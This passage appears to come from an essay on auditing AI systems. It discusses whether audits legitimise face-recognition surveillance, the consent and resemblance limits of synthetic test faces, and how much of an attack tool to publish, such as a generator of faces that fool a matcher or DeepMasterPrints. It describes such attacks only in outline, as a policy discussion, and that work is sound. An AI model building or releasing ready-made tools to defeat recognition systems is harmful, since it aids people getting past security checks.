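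Raji, Gebru and colleagues also worry that audits make harmful products look respectable. If a police force uses a face matcher that often mistakes one Black woman for another, a more accurate version may spare some Black women a false accusation. But it will also track people better, and its opponents will have lost an argument against it. Raji, Gebru and colleagues conclude that a bad audit result can justify stopping a system, but a good one can't justify deploying it. An auditor can't control how others use the results, but can decline to test systems for tasks that nobody should automate, or say in the published audit that accuracy isn't the only objection.

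### Do synthetic faces solve these problems?

Synthetic faces help most with privacy. An auditor can publish thousands of them, with labels for race and gender, without exposing a real person's photograph. Generating faces also avoids the search for more photographs of people from groups underrepresented in existing collections.

But the generator needs real photographs for training, so the problem of consent moves to the training data and may involve more people. Na and colleagues used CelebA-HQ, a standard training set for face generators, which has 30,000 photographs of 6,217 celebrities. The *Saving Face* test used 80 celebrities. Another common training set, FFHQ, comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Its photographs are licensed for reuse, but the people in them didn't necessarily agree to help train a face generator.

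A generated face may also resemble a real person. Na and colleagues tried random generated faces on their own classifier, which was trained on CelebA-HQ images. It matched faces to 200 celebrities with more than 90% confidence when the generator was trained on FFHQ, and to 274 when the generator was trained on CelebA-HQ. This is only weak evidence of resemblance, because the classifier had to give every face one of 307 names. An auditor who plans to publish generated faces could first compare them with the training photographs and remove close matches.

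Synthetic faces do not solve the labelling problem, because their gender and race are only what raters see in them, and there is no real person to ask. Using synthetic faces also does not make an audit less likely to improve a surveillance product.

### Publishing a tool that attackers can use

A generator that produces faces a face matcher gets wrong is useful both to auditors and to people trying to get past the matcher, so the tester has to decide how much of the generator to release.

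| Choice | What other researchers can do | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything, including the trained generator | Repeat the test and try out defences | A ready-made tool |
| Publish the method and results, and share the rest on request | Check the reasoning, and repeat the test if they get access | Instructions for building the tool |
| Tell only the developer | Nothing until someone publishes | Nothing unless the report leaks |

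Fully publishing an attack is easiest to defend when its parts are already public. Na and colleagues released the code for their attack on face recognition, which combines StyleGAN2, a published encoder and a published search method. A capable attacker could have put these together without the released code, so withholding it would have delayed misuse only slightly.

Releasing a finished attack is more dangerous than releasing the method behind it. Repeating the DeepMasterPrints search takes days and requires a copy of the matcher, but someone who has the finished print needs only a way to present it to a sensor. A generator trained against a particular product is nearly as convenient, since it can make new attacks almost instantly. For both, it is usually better to publish only the error rates and a few examples, and to make the rest available to the developer and to researchers who can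 explain why they need it. But somebody then has to decide who qualifies, which can bring back the favouritism that Longpre and colleagues criticise in company programmes.

Even a harmless test can be worth keeping partly private, because a developer who has every test input can fix the system for those inputs alone. Transluce may hold back some of its attack prompts to check whether a fix works more generally. Raji and Buolamwini likewise gave no company the Gender Shades portraits before the second test, although the original paper described the collection well enough for IBM researchers to rebuild it.

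Telling only the developer makes most sense when a flaw is serious and the developer can fix it quickly. Even then, it makes sense only with a deadline, because the company could otherwise ignore the report. It offers much less protection if anyone can download the model, because the developer can release a corrected version but can't recall copies already downloaded. Transluce's policy allows it to withhold the most dangerous details in such cases, but this also keeps them from the people running those copies.
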